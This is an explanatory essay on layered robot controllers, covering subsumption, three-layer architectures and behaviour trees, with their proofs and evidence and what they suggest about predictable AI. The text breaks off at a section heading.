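# Layered heuristic controllers in robotics and control engineering, and what they teach about predictable AI

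## What a layered controller is, and what it is compared with

A layered controller runs a machine by combining several simpler controllers, called *modules*, each with one limited job. A fixed procedure, called *arbitration*, determines which module's command reaches the motors. In *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024) find this pattern in power systems, communication networks, robots and bacteria, and say that no coherent theory of it exists. Many modules are heuristic, meaning that an engineer wrote them as workable rules of thumb rather than deriving them from a definition of the best behaviour. Layered controllers are usually contrasted with a *single-objective agent*, which chooses every action to maximise one numerical score. This contrast matters for AI because neural networks now do a growing share of the controlling, and nobody can read their workings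 the way one reads a rule.

### The feedback loop

A household thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. The heating changes the room's temperature, which changes the next measurement. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, on the companion site to a control-engineering textbook, defines feedback as this kind of mutual influence between connected systems. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois name the parts. The machine or process under control is the *plant*. Sensors measure it, actuators such as motors and valves act on it, and the *controller* turns sensor signals into actuator signals using a rule called the *control law*.

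The *state* of a machine is the smallest set of numbers that, together with its future commands, determines its future behavior. For a wheeled robot in a corridor, position, heading and speed are usually enough. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses x for the state, u for the command and y for the sensor output. The equation dx/dt = f(x, u) gives the rate at which the state changes, and y = h(x, u) gives the sensor output. The sensor output often reveals only part of the state. For example, a satellite receiver may give a robot's position but not its heading.

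A *closed-loop* controller computes each command from the current state, whereas an *open-loop* controller plays back a planned sequence. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot crossing a grid. In still air, both kinds of controller reach the goal. When a gust pushes the robot off its path, only the closed-loop controller corrects course and reaches it. But careless feedback can also make a machine unstable, carry sensor noise into its motion and link parts that would otherwise behave independently, according to FBSwiki.

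Layering divides this work by speed. The Apollo missions split it into guidance, which planned a trajectory, navigation, which estimated the craft's state, and control, which applied the forces. Planning a route takes a long time to compute but can be done infrequently, while the simple calculations that keep a craft stable must run constantly. According to Gammelli and colleagues, a typical small drone updates its three-dimensional map about twice a second, its planner about ten times and its flight controller about two hundred times. The layers exchange only a few agreed signals, such as a reference path sent down and a tracking error sent back up.

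### One score or several modules

*Hierarchical Control*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a delivery robot whose controller has three layers. The top layer holds a list of named locations, looks up the coordinates of the next one and passes them to the middle layer with a limit of 200 steps. The middle layer turns the robot left if a whisker sensor at the front is touching something, and otherwise steers towards the target. The bottom layer carries out the steering and reports the robot's position, its heading and whether the whisker is touching anything. Only the top layer uses the location names, and it does not represent obstacles. It moves on to the next location when the robot arrives or the 200 steps run out, so anyone who reads the code can predict that a blocked doorway will make the robot miss a delivery.

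The textbook's robot cannot stop. Suppose a similar one has brakes and a range sensor, and has to choose between two routes along a corridor. Route 1 offers progress of 1.0 with a collision risk of 0.005, or one trip in 200. Route 2 offers progress of 0.4 and no risk. A single-objective agent might rank them by

score = progress − w × risk

where w is the price of a collision in units of progress. With w = 100, route 1 scores 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and beats route 2 at 0.4. With w = 200, route 1 scores 0 and route 2 wins. The choice flips at w = 120. Nothing in the corridor has changed, and a designer who cannot say whether a collision should cost 100 or 200 cannot say which way the robot will go.

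Now add a module with the rule "stop if anything is within half a metre". There is no w in it, so the robot brakes at the same distance whichever route the score has picked. The rule does have a number of its own, but an engineer can check half a metre against the braking distance with a tape measure, and there is no such check on how many deliveries a collision is worth. (The rule also does nothing to choose a route, and it will happily leave the robot standing behind a parked trolley all afternoon.)

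Raising w would make the robot avoid any risk it can, but real routes all carry some risk, so a large enough w keeps the robot in its charging bay. Self-driving research shows how hard it is to set a weight between these extremes. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the field's simplest safety term as a fixed penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) took nine published scoring functions and calculated what each would give to a car that crashes halfway to its destination and to a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. They then calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally. Even for the strictest function, that rate was about 2,000 times their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

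One of the nine came from a racing game, and all of them were research prototypes. Knox and colleagues also note that there may be a reason to penalize crashes lightly, because a learner penalized heavily for early crashes may learn never to move. So the result is good evidence that people set w badly, but weaker evidence that they could not set it well. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the scoring by trial and error.

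Hand-written rules also have weaknesses, which Gammelli and colleagues list when discussing finite state machines (tables of modes with rules for moving between them). The number of modes can multiply with every factor that matters, and the robot responds sensibly only to situations the designer foresaw. A table of permitted behaviours also provides no way to compare two of them, so the half-metre rule cannot be used to decide whether route 2 is worth its extra time. A score allows that comparison, so many designs use one to choose routes and put fixed rules underneath it.

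### Four kinds of arbitration

Say a trolley stands 0.4 metres ahead of a robot. The robot's travel module commands a speed of 1.0 metre per second, and its obstacle module commands zero. The speed sent to the motors depends on how the controller arbitrates between the two commands.

Under *fixed priority*, the designer ranks the modules once, and the highest-ranking module that issues a command controls the motors. If the obstacle module ranks highest, the robot stops. The roboticist Rodney Brooks used a fixed ranking in his subsumption design, in which higher layers can suppress signals in the layers below (*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, 1986).

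*Weighted combination* lets every module contribute to the command. If travel has a weight of 0.7 and obstacle avoidance 0.3, the motors receive 0.7 metres per second and the robot still hits the trolley, only more slowly. Scheutz and Andronache give another example in *Architectural Mechanisms for Dynamic Changes of Behavior Selection Strategies in Behavior-Based Systems*. An agent can safely move left or down, but the sum of the two commands moves it diagonally into an obstacle. Blending can also help, as in their reverse example, where the agent's only way through is a diagonal that no module would command alone.

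*Switching on conditions* uses a test outside the modules to determine which one is in charge. For example, a waiting module takes over when the gap falls below half a metre and returns control to the travel module once the gap exceeds 0.8 metres. Unlike a fixed ranking, this method can give different modules priority in different circumstances. Brooks gives the example of a robot that inspects railway tracks, for which getting off the line matters far more once a train is coming. Behaviour trees switch this way, as does the Simplex architecture, which replaces an untrusted controller with a trusted backup.

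With *filtering*, one controller proposes a command and a supervisor, the filter, changes it only as much as safety requires. For example, the filter might cap the speed in metres per second at the gap in metres minus 0.5, or at zero if that number is negative. At a gap of 3 metres, the travel command of 1.0 metres per second is unchanged. The filter cuts it to 0.2 at 0.7 metres and to zero at 0.4 metres.

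Scheutz and Andronache distinguish competitive arbitration, which uses one module's command, from cooperative arbitration, which merges commands. Priority and switching are competitive, and weighting is cooperative. Filtering doesn't fit neatly into either category because only one controller proposes commands. They also ask whether arbitration happens in the wiring between modules or in a separate component. This matters to an inspector, who can test a separate component by itself.

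### Policies that come from training

A *policy* is the complete mapping from an agent's situation to its action. The delivery robot's rules together form a policy. In *reinforcement learning*, the designer supplies a *reward*, a number that arrives after each step, instead of writing the policy. The learner tries actions and adjusts its policy to increase the total reward it can expect. Gammelli and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The policy is often a neural network, a function with a great many adjustable numbers (*parameters*) that turns sensor readings into a command. Training changes the parameters. If the trained robot brakes at half a metre, that rule isn't written in its code, so a tester has to discover it by running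 the robot.

Having a single objective is different from being learned. An engineer can write an optimiser by hand with a readable score, and a module inside a layered controller can be a neural network. Training on a score also doesn't guarantee a policy that maximises it, since learning is imperfect. Gammelli and colleagues describe a field moving from separate modules towards single networks that turn camera input into motor commands, with classical algorithms returning as safety layers and fallbacks around the network.

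### Predictable, safe and coherent

A machine is *predictable* if an outsider can say in advance what it will do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate outcomes such as performance and safety, without requiring them to foresee every movement. Predictability differs from reliability because a failure can be predictable, as *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) points out. For example, the textbook's robot turns left whenever its whisker touches something. If turning left would send it down a staircase, it would still turn and fall, and anyone who knew the rule could predict this.

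A *safe* machine stays out of a list of bad states. In Matni and colleagues' formulation, the designer fixes a set of permitted states and a set of permitted commands, and the machine must remain inside both at all times. If the list of bad states covers collisions but omits falls, a robot that falls down the stairs still meets its safety specification. Safety does not require full predictability. Suppose a neural network picks the route for reasons nobody can reconstruct, while a filter underneath holds the speed at zero near obstacles. An outsider cannot predict which corridor the robot will take but can predict that it will be stationary half a metre from a trolley.

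An agent is *coherent* if its choices are consistent enough that no series of trades leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Suppose a robot will spend a little battery charge to swap route A for route B, a little more to swap B for C, and more again to swap C for A. It ends up back on route A with less charge. The robot with w = 100 never does this, because it ranks every option by one number, but it still collides about once in 200 trips on route 1. People disagree about whether a robot made of modules must either behave like a single-objective agent or be open to such losses.

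A controller can be hard to predict even when each of its modules is readable. The delivery robot's layers are each simple, but *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* stresses that their joint behaviour is complex, and Brooks started from the principle that complex behaviour may merely reflect a complex environment. Someone who has read every rule can predict how the robot will respond to a given sensor reading, but to predict its behaviour over a whole afternoon, they would also need to know who will be in the corridor.

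### What each kind of evidence can establish

A demonstration shows that a design can work at least once, somewhere. Brooks's robot wandered around unprepared laboratory areas and computer rooms, which was worth knowing, but such a run gives no failure rate. The robot on route 1, with its risk of 0.005 per trip, has a 61% chance of completing 100 trips without a collision if trips are independent. An observer would need about 600 collision-free trips in a row to reject a risk that high with 95% confidence.

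Proofs cover cases that nobody has tried, provided the assumptions hold. Matni and colleagues assume a model with no error and no noise, and acknowledge that real systems have both. *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2025) proves that a fast tracking controller will follow a slow planner with computable precision. The result applies to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. It guarantees that the machine's output meets its constraints, such as keeping clear of a wall, at each of the planner's time steps, but extending the guarantee to the time between steps requires a further argument.

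In controlled experiments, both in simulation and on real hardware, Scheutz and Andronache compared robots that switch between methods of arbitration with robots that keep to one. The robots that switched performed significantly better in a variety of tasks. Scheutz and Andronache had chosen the seven circumstances they tested because they expected switching to help in them, so the result can't be generalized to arbitrary tasks.

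Field records include situations that no experimenter thought to stage, but nobody controls the conditions. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the automation shuts off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues describe the standard criticisms that the figure leaves out how hard the driving was, which software was running and how bad the averted outcome would have been. The figure also depends on the safety driver. With the same software, a nervous driver who takes over early lowers the miles per disengagement and may raise the miles per collision.

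## Subsumption: how it works and what the robots built on it showed

Until the mid-1980s, most researchers gave a mobile robot a sensing system that turned camera or sonar readings into a model of the surroundings, a planner that used the model to work out a sequence of actions, and an execution system that carried them out. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat calls this design *sense-plan-act* and compares carrying out such a plan to running a computer program. Researchers assumed planning was the hard part, so nearly all the research went into planning and modelling.

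*Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) reviews three robots of this kind: Shakey in California, the Stanford Cart, and Hilare in Toulouse. They were extremely slow, even though they used the most powerful computers available and worked in surroundings that their builders had at least partly prepared. Perception and building the model took most of the computing time. In some Shakey experiments a person secretly moved a block, usually about once in a run of many hours. The only thing that changed around the Cart was the angle of the sun, but the moving shadows upset its estimate of its own position and made it fail.

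Brooks wanted to replace the work he was describing, but Gat, who thought Brooks went too far in rejecting planning, lists much the same faults. The world may change while the planner is computing. A step may turn out differently from what the plan assumed, and the robot then carries out the remaining steps in the wrong place. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome" because somebody has to chase the robot and press the emergency stop.

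### Layers that nobody alters

A sense-plan-act robot can't move until every stage exists. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* instead divides the work by the robot's observable behavior into eight *levels of competence*, each of which includes all those below it. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, and at level 1 it also wanders. Level 2 adds heading for distant places that look reachable, and level 3 adds building maps and planning routes. The remaining levels run from noticing changes in the surroundings (level 4) to reasoning about how objects behave (level 7).

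The designer builds a complete controller for level 0, debugs it thoroughly and never alters it again. Level 1 is a second layer of modules that can read signals inside the first layer and replace some of them. Level 2 is added on top in the same way. The robot works as soon as the first layer is finished, and if an upper layer produces nothing in time, the lower layer's commands still reach the motors. This protects well against an upper layer that goes silent, but not against one that keeps sending wrong commands, since these override the lower layer just as effectively as right ones.

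Each module is a small finite state machine with a few variables of its own. In any state it does one of four things: send a message, update a variable, test a condition and branch, or wait for an event such as an incoming message or the end of a delay. Brooks needed no more than eight states for any module he had written. Wires carry messages from one module's output to another's input. Each input holds only the latest message, so a message is lost if another arrives before the module has read it. Brooks remarks that this happens quite often, and the sender gets no acknowledgement. The modules share no memory, and no central module directs them.

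An upper layer takes control through a wire attached to a lower one. If the wire ends at a module's output, it *inhibits* that output, and anything the module sends there is lost for a set time. If the wire ends at an input, it *suppresses* the usual signal, replacing it with its own message.

### Tracing one command

The level 0 controller has six modules. Sonar turns the readings from a ring of twelve range sensors into a map of nearby obstacles. Feelforce treats each obstacle as the source of a repulsive force and adds up the forces. If the total is large, Runaway sends an escape command to Turn, which rotates the robot and passes the rest of the command to Forward. Meanwhile, Collide checks for obstacles directly ahead and, if it detects one, signals Forward to halt.

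Level 1 adds two modules. Wander produces a new random heading every ten seconds or so, and Avoid adjusts it in four steps:

1. Wait until both a force from Feelforce and a heading from Wander have arrived.
2. Treat the heading as an attractive force and add it to the repulsive ones.
3. If the resulting movement would take less than a second, go back to waiting and send nothing.
4. Otherwise, convert the result into a turn and a distance, and send them to Turn.

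The repulsive forces fall with the square of the distance. Suppose an obstacle d metres away pushes with a force of 1/d², and the heading pulls straight ahead with a force of 2. A box 1 metre in front pushes back with a force of 1, and a wall 2 metres to the left pushes right with a force of 0.25. The sum is 1 forwards and 0.25 to the right, so the robot turns about 14 degrees to the right and drives forward.

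Avoid's command suppresses Runaway's at the input to Turn, so the layers have a fixed order of priority. But Avoid's command already combines the intended direction of travel with the repulsion from obstacles. No upper layer alters the connection from Collide to Forward, so the robot stops for an obstacle directly ahead whichever layer is steering.

Under the rule about unaltered layers, level 0's code stays the same when level 1 is added, but Runaway's commands no longer reach the motors while Avoid is sending its own. Engineers who tested level 0 alone for a week would learn a lot about the combined robot's halt reflex but much less about its steering, which now depends on Avoid.

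At level 2 a module called Pathplan supplies headings in place of Wander's. Avoid still adjusts them, so Pathplan has to keep checking measurements from the wheels to track where the robot actually went. Sometimes the sonar picked out a goal on the far side of a wall. With the numbers above, a wall straight ahead cancels the pull at about 0.7 metres, where 1/d² reaches 2. Avoid then sends nothing and the robot stands still. Brooks's robot got out of this because another level 2 module, Whenlook, starts a new search for open space once the robot has been idle for a few seconds.

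### Allen and Herbert

The 1985 memo version of *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* demonstrated the design only in simulation. By the time the journal version appeared in March 1986, a physical robot, later known as Allen, had run for a few hours without hitting anything, though Brooks notes that the moving obstacles "have been careful to move slowly". Two people could herd the robot through doors or between rows of disk drives by walking towards it. The vision system meant for level 2 wasn't ready, so a simpler program that found corridors by sonar took its place. The evidence therefore covers two of the eight levels and a provisional version of a third.

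Allen's successors exposed a fault in the message scheme. *A Behavior-Based Arm Controller* (Connell, 1988) gives an example in which an upper module sends a single command that blocks lower modules from using a wire for a fixed time. The robot finishes the action early, and a lower module sends its own single command while the wire is still blocked. That command is lost, even though the robot is free to act and every module is working as designed. Connell's remedy was to have modules repeat their commands continuously, so that an upper module holds the wire only while it keeps sending. Brooks's group adopted this. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) reports that each message now blocked a wire for two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds on most of the robots.

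Connell wrote the controller for Herbert, a robot meant to find empty soda cans in offices and bring them back. *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, the full report on the robot, describes over 40 behaviours running on 24 processors. Fifteen of the behaviours controlled the arm, and none passed its findings to another.

The arm found a can by a chain of reflexes. The hand moved down until switches on the fingertips touched a surface, then hopped forwards along it. When infrared beams in front of the hand met an object, one behaviour raised the hand over the top and another pushed it forwards, so the can passed between the fingers and broke another beam. The hand closed on anything that broke that beam. Another behaviour stopped the arm to give the fingers time to close, and another returned the arm to its home position whenever it had stopped elsewhere. Connell wrote this last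 behaviour to rescue a stuck arm, and found that it also brought back the can. Because the controller did not rely on a fixed sequence of steps, a person could put a can straight into the hand and the arm would retract with it.

Brooks counts Herbert among the successes and describes it finding its way around, recognising can-like objects and picking them up. Gat calls its abilities impressive but says it was very unreliable and that there is no record of it completing a whole retrieval without a flaw. These accounts could both be accurate. Neither gives success rates for the steps, but if a retrieval took ten steps and each worked nine times in ten, the whole sequence would succeed only about 35% of the time. Gat also says that no later robot built on subsumption matched what Herbert could do, and takes this as a sign that the design had reached its limit.

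### Tooth and Rocky III

In the summer of 1989 another group completed Tooth, a robot 30 centimetres long with two small processors, each with about 2,000 bytes of memory. It searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. A year later an outdoor robot called Rocky III used the same control method for a similar task. Gat reports that both ran many dozens of trials without failing.

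They too had layered controllers, but an upper layer gave a lower one input or advice instead of replacing its results. For example, an upper layer might pass down a heading, and the lower layer would work out a safe turn. Parts of Allen already worked like this, since Pathplan's headings went through Avoid before they reached the wheels. In subsumption, though, the designer chose where to attach each wire, and nothing prevented a wire from an upper layer being attached below the module that looked out for obstacles.

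The robots differed in their jobs and sensors as well as in how their layers interacted, so comparing them can't establish that advising works better than overriding. Gat concedes that Herbert, which had to find its cans with a laser vision system, was the much more ambitious machine. It might have dropped as many cans with advisory layers. A better test would keep the robot and the task the same, change only how the layers interact, and count failures over enough runs. Researchers later ran a comparison closer to this on OBELIX, a robot that learned its behaviours.

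"Many dozens" of trials could mean 60, and 60 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 5%, at 95% confidence. That is still far better than any recorded result for Herbert. Gat was lead author on a paper about Tooth and Rocky III and had a stake in the method it described, much as Brooks did with Allen.

Brooks acknowledges that the demonstrations could settle little. He writes that nothing guarantees useful behaviour will emerge from the interaction of modules, and that designers rely on "expectations without hard proofs". He also says that his group and the planning researchers had tackled human abilities in different orders, which made their successes hard to compare.

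### When upper layers reach into lower ones

Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone tried subsumption on a simulated aircraft and described the results in *Experiments with the Subsumption Architecture* (1991). Their main complaint, which Gat quotes at length, was that the design is not modular enough. Upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so designers cannot work on each layer independently. A small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the aircraft, could require redesigning the whole controller.

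The Avoid module, for example, needs the force that Feelforce computes, which is an internal signal of level 0. A designer who found a better way to dodge obstacles without adding up forces could not simply swap it in, because Avoid would lose its input. The rule against altering a finished layer therefore gives later layers a stable base, but it also restricts designers, because a layer is hard to change once others depend on its internals.

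Connell had raised the same objection three years earlier from inside Brooks's laboratory. A team might debug a lower behaviour and then have to rebuild it radically because the next layer needed a signal it didn't produce. Connell proposed that behaviours should depend only on each other's effects in the world, and Herbert's arm was built this way. Two behaviours could stop the arm when it was time to retract it, and two others started the retraction whenever they detected that the arm had stopped. No wire connected the two pairs, so a designer could add a third behaviour that triggered retraction without changing the two that carried it out.

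Hartley and Pipitone tried this kind of communication and, except in a few cases, did not find it useful, because very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. Herbert's stopped arm is a convenient signal because retracting makes sense whether the hand has caught a can or reached the edge of its range. An aircraft has fewer signals like that. A steady descent at 100 metres is correct on the approach to a runway and an emergency almost anywhere else, and the altimeter reads the same in both cases.

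They also objected that ranking one behaviour "higher" than another was sometimes completely artificial, and that sometimes the lower one ought to win. On Allen the lower layer does win in one case, because Brooks gave Collide its own wire to Forward on this particular robot, but the architecture's only general mechanism lets higher layers override lower ones. In Gat's reading, the one tool subsumption provides for combining modules often doesn't work.

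By contrast, Brooks reports that his group built the controller of Genghis, a six-legged walking robot weighing a kilogram, entirely by adding layers, without changing any part that already worked. The first layers let it stand up and walk without sensing anything. Later ones used force measurements to adapt to rough ground and lift the legs over obstacles, and the last made the robot follow people by their body heat. Genghis and the aircraft together suggest that a controller can be built this way but that the design doesn't ensure it, and nobody measured how often the approach fails.

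By 1990 Brooks had a new programming language that grouped modules into larger behaviours and did not let one behaviour reach inside another. This dealt with much of the complaint about internal signals. Behaviours could still suppress one another, so the problem of ranking them remained. (Behaviour trees, a later design, move the ranking into a separate structure that a designer can edit without touching the modules.)

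### Can a robot do without a model of the world?

Brooks's work on robots led him to the *physical grounding hypothesis*, which holds that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors. In his experience, designers who accept this soon have no need for traditional symbolic representations. He wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, though the robot must sense the right things often enough. He also argued that a complete internal model of the surroundings is impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action.

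Brooks supported this with the history of life. Single-celled organisms appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and mammals 250 million years ago, but writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that moving about and surviving in a changing environment is the hard part of intelligence, and that language and expert reasoning are fairly simple once it is in place. One could equally argue that evolution sped up because symbols are so powerful, and that engineers should therefore start with them. Brooks considered this objection and answered that robots based on symbols had performed worse than his. That was a fair point against the robots of the 1980s, but it relies on uncontrolled comparisons, as does the rest of the dispute. The time evolution took to produce an ability is also weak evidence of how hard that ability is to engineer.

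Some tasks cannot be done from current sensor readings alone. Suppose two junctions in a maze look identical, but the way out is left at one and right at the other. A controller with no memory gives the same command whenever its sensors read the same, so it must get one of the junctions wrong. Unless better sensors can tell the junctions apart, the robot has to keep some record of where it has been. Brooks's modules did have variables and timers, so the disagreement was over how much a robot should store and in what form.

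Brooks's own laboratory moved some way towards using maps. In its robot Toto, a new behaviour assigned itself to each landmark the robot came across, and links connected the behaviours for neighbouring places. To reach a goal, Toto followed activity that spread out from the goal along these links. Brooks stresses that no central data structure held the map, but it was still a map, and Toto could plan paths with it. Chalfant (1994), in *Planning in Subsumption Architectures*, went further and gave each module a predictor with a partial model of the world, so that a planner could try out alternatives in a simulated future.

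Brooks was more critical of designs that put a conventional planner on top of reactive modules. He thought these designs performed a little better but only postponed the problems caused by the planner's limitations.

### Three layers, sorted by what they remember

Gat reports that such designs nevertheless became the standard. Tooth and Rocky III were reliable, but their builders could not give them a new task without rewriting the program. At about the same time, at least three groups, one of which included Connell, arrived at similar solutions. They kept a fast reactive controller at the bottom and a slow planner, the *deliberator*, at the top. They placed a *sequencer* between the two to select the behaviour the controller should run next and supply its settings.

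Gat explains the convergence by what each component stores. Any stored information, such as a map, a plan or the number of the current step, can stop matching the world. Sense-plan-act robots had problems because they stored so much. A purely reactive robot avoids these problems but has to rely on its current sensor readings, which can be wrong. For example, sonar pulses can glance off a smooth wall and never return, so the robot stops detecting the wall. It would then help the robot to remember that a wall was there a moment ago.

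Gat's solution is to sort algorithms by their memory. Those with little or no stored state go in the controller, those that remember the past go in the sequencer, and those that predict the future go in the deliberator. The controller may keep some information, but only for a short, fixed time, so an error in it cannot last longer than that. Each step of the controller's calculation must also finish within a fixed time, whereas the deliberator has no such limit. Gat says these rules come from observing which programs had worked on robots, not from theory.

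The worked example is Alfred, a cylindrical robot that entered two events at a 1993 contest. It came second in an event about escaping from a furnished office. In the other event, it was given a map of a maze but not its own position, and it had to find a coffeepot and deliver it. Alfred followed the walls and recorded its turns until the sequence matched only one place on the map. It was the only robot to finish, although it could not detect a coffeepot and someone had to tell it when one was near. One person wrote all the contest code in three days, and the basic behaviours took fewer than 200 lines. This is decent evidence that the design makes a robot quick to program. A contest between different teams' machines has the same weakness as a test of the architecture as comparing Tooth with Herbert.

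Gat also asks that modules detect their own failures. Any algorithm for a real robot will sometimes fail, but designers can try to write one that always detects its failures, so that the sequencer or deliberator can try something else. A simple wall-following algorithm, for example, steers by the distance to the wall beside the robot. If the echo disappears, the wall seems far away, and the robot turns towards it and hits it. Alfred's version rejected any reading much longer than the last known distance and steered back to the heading the robot had held at the last good reading. If the robot travelled more than two metres without another good reading, it stopped.

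That check works because the designer knew how sonar goes wrong and had something to compare each reading with. Collisions were harder to detect. Alfred sensed them from the current its motors drew, and by the time the current rose, mechanical strain had already built up in the drive. Stopping would not have released the strain, because the motors would have worked to keep the wheels still. Gat therefore programmed the robot to back away for a few seconds, and he put this reaction in the controller, where it could act fastest, although the architecture's rules assigned it to the sequencer.

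## Behaviour trees: what can be proved about combined behaviours

A behaviour tree stores the ranking of modules in a separate structure, which the controller re-evaluates from the top many times a second. In *Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees*, Sprague, Özkahraman and colleagues (2018) credit computer game programmers with inventing the design to control in-game opponents, and cite a 2005 conference talk on the shooter *Halo 2*.

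Programmers had usually written such characters as finite state machines, which became hard to maintain, as Colledanchise and Ögren (2017) explain in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*. A character that reacts to many events needs many transitions, and each transition specifies the next mode. A programmer who removes a mode has to revise every transition that led to it. Colledanchise and Ögren compare a transition to the *goto* statement of early programming languages, which jumps to another line without returning. A behaviour tree works more like a function call, in which a module runs and reports its result, and the node above it determines what happens next.

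### Ticks and return values

The root of the tree sends a signal called a *tick* at a fixed rate. Each node that receives the tick immediately returns *success*, *failure* or *running* to its parent, and a module acts only while ticks reach it.

The nodes at the ends of the branches, called *leaves*, are either conditions or actions. A *condition* checks whether something is true and returns success or failure. An *action* sends commands to the motors. It returns running while it works, success once it achieves its goal and failure if it can't.

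The nodes above them route the ticks. A *sequence* ticks its children from left to right and moves on only when a child returns success. If a child returns failure or running, the sequence stops and returns the same value. A *fallback* moves on only when a child returns failure, so it tries alternatives in order. *Parallel* nodes tick all their children, and *decorators* alter a single child's result, for example by turning running into failure after ten seconds.

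Suppose the textbook's delivery robot has a tray and a battery gauge. Its tree could be a sequence with two children:

- **Battery guard**, a fallback: the condition "battery above 20%?", then the action "charge".
- **Delivery task**, a sequence of three parts:
  - a fallback: "parcel in tray?", then "fetch parcel"
  - a fallback: "at the office?", then "drive to office"
  - the action "hand over parcel"

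Four ticks from a working day show how it runs.

| Situation | Battery above 20%? | Parcel in tray? | At the office? | Action that runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery at 60%, tray empty | success | failure | not ticked | fetch parcel |
| Parcel loaded | success | success | failure | drive to office |
| Someone lifts the parcel out on the way | success | failure | not ticked | fetch parcel |
| Battery falls to 20% | failure | not ticked | not ticked | charge |

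On the first tick, the battery condition returns success, so the guard also returns success without ticking "charge". The root moves on to the delivery task. The tray is empty, so the tick reaches "fetch parcel", which returns running. Every node above it passes that value up.

On the third tick, "drive to office" no longer receives ticks and the robot turns back, although nobody wrote a transition from driving to fetching. On the fourth, the guard returns running, so the root does not reach the task. As drawn, the guard gives up control as soon as the battery passes 20% again, so the robot may switch rapidly between charging and working. If the charger were broken, "charge" would return failure, the root would too, and the robot would stand still with 20% of its battery left.

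### Subsumption as a fallback

Colledanchise and Ögren prove that a fallback reproduces the priority ranking of a subsumption controller. The designer lists the controllers from highest to lowest priority. Each returns running when it needs the motors and failure when it doesn't, and never returns success. Each tick therefore skips the idle controllers and stops at the first that needs to act. In their example the controllers are "stop if overheated", "recharge if needed" and "do other tasks", and the tree makes the same choice as the ranking in all eight combinations of controllers that do and don't need to act.

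This proof treats subsumption as a ranking of complete controllers and omits the wires that connected upper layers to the insides of lower ones. Brooks's lower layers also kept running while a higher layer had control, whereas a fallback does not tick a lower-priority action while a higher-priority one is running.

### What a tree inherits from its parts

The formal account describes every subtree by a controller and three regions. If x is the state of the robot and its surroundings, the controller f gives the state one time step later:

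x(k+1) = f(x(k))

Every state belongs to the success region S, the failure region F or the running region R, according to what the subtree would return there. Two subtrees combine as follows:

- In Sequence(1, 2), subtree 2 is in control wherever x lies in S₁, and subtree 1 everywhere else.
- In Fallback(1, 2), subtree 2 is in control wherever x lies in F₁, and subtree 1 everywhere else.

The subtree in control supplies the return value. The combination is itself a controller with three regions, so a theorem about two subtrees can be applied repeatedly to build a large tree.

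Colledanchise and Ögren call a subtree *finite-time successful* if there is a time limit τ and a region R′ within R such that every execution starting in R′ stays there until it reaches S, which it does within τ. A tree that combines two finite-time successful subtrees is not always finite-time successful itself.

A sequence inherits the property if S₁ = R₂′ ∪ S₂, meaning that subtree 1 returns success in exactly the states where subtree 2 can finish or has already finished. The sequence then succeeds within τ₁ + τ₂. For example, a robot that opens a door and drives through it loses this guarantee if it sometimes bumps the door shut on the way, because it then leaves S₁ before reaching S₂.

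A fallback inherits the property if S₂ lies inside R₁′ and R₁ = R₁′. Subtree 2 must leave the robot somewhere subtree 1 can finish, and subtree 1 may return running only where it is certain to finish. The limit is again τ₁ + τ₂. Colledanchise and Ögren apply this to a small humanoid robot that has to walk home. The tree tries walking first, which fails unless the robot is standing. It then tries standing up, which fails unless the robot is sitting, and finally sitting up. A robot lying on the floor thus carries out the three actions in reverse order. The limits are 10 seconds to sit up, 4 to stand and 10 to walk, or 24 in total. (The walk is at most half a metre at 0.1 metres per second, which takes 5 seconds, so 19 would do.)

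The rule about returning "running" is easy to break. When a delivery robot meets a blocked doorway, its drive action may keep returning "running", and the fallback above it will never try another door. A limit like the textbook robot's 200 steps makes the stuck action return "failure", so the fallback can try the next door.

A subtree is *safe* if no path that starts in a region I ever enters an obstacle region O, where the designer chooses both regions. To protect an arbitrary task, the designer places a guard before it in a sequence. The guard must be safe and must return the machine to the guard's success region within a time limit. The guard's starting region must also surround that success region with a margin of width d. If the task always moves the state by less than d in one time step, the whole sequence is safe.

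The theorem requires nothing else of the task, which could be a neural network that nobody can read. (The Simplex architecture's switch to a trusted backup divides the work in a similar way.)

The worked example is a battery guard for a robot that can be up to 100 units from its charger. The guard takes over when the charge falls to 20% or below, then drives the robot home at one unit per step, using 0.1 percentage points of charge per step. The robot's task uses less than 5 points per step, so the battery still holds more than 15% when the guard takes over. The longest drive home uses 10 points, so the robot arrives with more than 5% left.

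The proof depends on how far the robot can wander and on the accuracy of its gauge. A robot that could wander 200 units away would need 20 points to get home and might not have them. A gauge that read ten points too high could also strand the robot. Colledanchise and Ögren acknowledge that treating every leaf as finite-time successful is a strong assumption, and they call their humanoid's grasping "somewhat unreliable". For uncertain actions, they calculate the whole tree's chance of success from the chances of its leaves, which must be known in advance.

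### Replacing a module

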